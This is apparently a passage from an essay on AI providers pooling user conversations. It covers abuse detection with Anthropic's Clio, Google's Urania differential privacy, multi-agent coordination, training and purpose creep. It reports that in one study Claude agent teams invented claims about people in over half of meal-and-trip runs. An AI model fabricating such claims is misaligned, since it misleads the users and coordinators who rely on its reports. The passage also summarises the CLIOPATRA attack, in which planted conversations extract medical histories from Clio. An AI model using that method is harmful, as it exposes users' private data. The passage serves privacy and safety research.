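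OpenAI doesn't explain how it first connected the accounts, but anyone who could read both would notice the shared institute and channel. If each account had been in its own compartment, someone checking one would have found political posts in German, and someone checking the other would have found requests for logos. Some evidence would have remained, because the posts were public and the operators asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. But OpenAI might have banned one operator without discovering the other's channels.

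A clearer example comes from Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system exposed a network of automated accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, so even a perfect check of each account separately would have missed the violation.

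Even a provider that compares all its accounts sees only part of a campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another Russian campaign, which OpenAI disrupted in October 2026. Local employees wrote much of its material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

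A separate team could compare accounts solely to catch misuse, without giving sales staff, model trainers or other customers access to conversations. Anthropic restricts the results of Clio's safety runs to a small number of authorised staff, who investigate before banning anyone. But limiting the team to a fixed list of warning signs would lose some of the benefit, since Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Delaying the results would let the abuse continue. Publishing the detection method would help offenders avoid detection, so Anthropic keeps the number of groups that Clio forms secret.

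### Finding out how assistants are used and fail

Anthropic also uses Clio for research. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, using the same kind of numerical representation as a document search. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. Clio then arranges the rest from broad topics to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

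Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented chats to the right broad topic. To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade the output at each stage for 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the short answers and none of the group summaries. The grader was 98% accurate on a separate test, so it could have missed a few cases.

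Clio showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging job applications and Dungeons & Dragons games, and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. A job applicant whose request triggers a filter can't tell that other applicants have the same problem.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, which the researchers never saw. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic published the aggregate data.

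The privacy of these summaries is in dispute. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, however, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations, and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of invented target chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn enough about a study to try it.

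Kairouz also helped design Google's alternative, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which relies on differential privacy instead of a model's discretion. *Urania* adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the conversations in each group. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200, and software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords.

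Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on public chatbot conversations. In the table, each total *ε* is the sum of the privacy budgets for all the steps, including choosing keywords.

| Privacy setting | Total *ε* | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania found | How often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% | Not tested |
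| Very low | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Stronger privacy removed most of the topics, cutting the number of groups from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. The judge's preference is weak evidence of quality, because the judge gave both systems' summaries an average of less than 1.4 out of 5 when scoring them separately. Even the strongest setting allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely, and the privacy guarantee covers single conversations rather than everything a user has typed.

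Google has since used Urania to study requests about images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) cites the evaluators' preference as evidence of Urania's quality. But the missing topics would matter more to someone looking for rare failures.

Research usually needs much less information than abuse detection. It rarely needs names, and it can use older data. For its pilot, Anthropic used conversations from April and May and released the data in August, when a slump in freight would probably have been obvious already. Apart from this delay, the release rules wouldn't protect the hauliers much, because Anthropic doesn't count patterns across a large population as a privacy harm. If 30 firms each had two employees asking about truck purchases, a minimum of 50 accounts wouldn't hide the group. Anthropic left business accounts out of the pilot, but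 small hauliers may well use personal ones.

### Coordinating people who share a resource

Separate agents can also serve their users worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios simulated four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge fixes before a release, patients with urgent needs seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging meals or trips. The users' wishes competed, but good compromises existed.

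The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The separate agents could message each other. Scores for the first two settings are percentages of the best possible result. Clinic scores measure how often an urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
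| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | Better than one agent for groups of 4 or 8, but not 16 |
| Merging fixes | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 | 95.3 / 91.8 |

For meals and trips, the single agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often placed an order before reading a message about it. When software made them read their messages first, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them.

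Missing information explains only part of the gap. When patients' details were spread over several calls and the team missed an urgent patient, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. In the computing task, only 10% of the Sonnet 5 agents in teams of 16 ever acted. The best fixes were telling agents what to prioritise and appointing a lead to direct them, and both kept a separate agent for each user.

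A narrower flow of information may therefore be enough. A lead could allocate computing time based on how urgent each job is, without knowing what the research is about. But it would have to trust what the agents told it, and in the meals and trips setting, over half of the Claude teams' runs included an invented claim about somebody. Giving the lead supporting documents would help it check such claims, but would also expose more of each user's information.

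These results also count only the users' interests. In the tender, better coordination between suppliers A and B would come at the buyer's expense.

### Improving the model from everyone's work

People who expect the largest gains from combining users' information mostly expect them to come from training. A human estimator learns from one career, but if a model's copies could merge what they learn, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, the model could learn from thousands of estimators' successes and mistakes and use those lessons to help every customer.

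Pooling users' information is especially useful for finding rare problems. Suppose an assistant misreads a certain kind of building plan in one session out of 100,000. A firm that runs 10,000 such sessions a year has about a 10% chance of encountering the fault that year, while a provider with a million such sessions a day would see it about ten times a day. Keeping patients' information separate could likewise hide a rare reaction between two medicines, and people could die as a result. Letting each user choose whether to share may not solve this, because people who refuse still benefit from what others contribute.

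But more data brings smaller gains once a lesson is common. For a simple average, combining data from 40 equally informative firms reduces the typical error by a factor of about 6.3 compared with using one firm's data. Doubling to 80 firms reduces the remaining error by only 29%. If most useful lessons are common, a provider could learn them from users who volunteer their data, so the case for using everyone's data depends on how many valuable lessons are rare.

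Engineers can still teach the assistant some rare lessons without using the customer's text. Once they understand why it misreads a plan, they can draw invented plans with the same feature and train it on those. For lessons common to many users, they can also use differentially private training, as Google does for its phone keyboard.

Neither approach works well when the valuable part is the user's own idea. A new method of proof would help other mathematicians, but teaching it to the model early could deprive its discoverer of the credit. The provider could ask permission, pay for the idea or wait for the discoverer to publish it.

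### Publishing to everyone

Another compromise is to let the provider combine information but require it to publish the result to everyone at the same time. If the hauliers could see the count as soon as the truck maker did, they could adjust their plans and bargain on more equal terms. The provider would still see the figures first, so it would have to stop its staff from trading on them or tipping off customers before the release. Publication suits totals much better than individual secrets, since publishing every bid before the deadline would ruin the tender.

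Equal access can create a new problem if everyone asks the same assistant what to do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared traffic forecast could lead many agents to react the same way. In the experiment, 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents choosing between two services used the available capacity better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. Hauliers who all asked one assistant about a published slump might similarly cancel their orders together and make the slump worse.

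### How permitted uses widen

The main objection to these compromises is that a provider allowed to combine information for one purpose will find other uses for it. Clio's history is some evidence of this. In 2024 Anthropic's own staff used Clio for research and safety. By 2026 outside researchers were choosing questions for it, and Anthropic hopes to expand that programme. When a research run reveals rule-breaking, Anthropic routinely passes the aggregated results to its safeguards team.

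Anthropic says its research use of Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour. But it may now combine the answers of people who take part in its research interviews with summaries of their own Claude use. Clio's safety runs omit the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to accounts. The protection in research runs therefore depends on settings that Anthropic can change.

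Anthropic disclosed these uses, and each has a reasonable justification, so this record shows that uses expanded, not that data was abused. Other organisations fared worse. Amazon employees got around the company's limits on using sellers' data, and the information-sharing reforms after 2001 gave Chelsea Manning access to diplomatic cables. These cases can't show how often permitted uses widen, because limits that hold get little attention.

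A company can rewrite its own policy, so a purpose limit is stronger if somebody else has to approve changes to it. Amazon's commitments to the European Commission work this way. Confidential computing could help enforce such a limit, because any new use would require a new program, which outside inspectors could reject. Deleting conversations once they have served their purpose would help too. A provider that deletes the hauliers' questions after 30 days can't sell a count of last year's questions, although it could start counting new ones.
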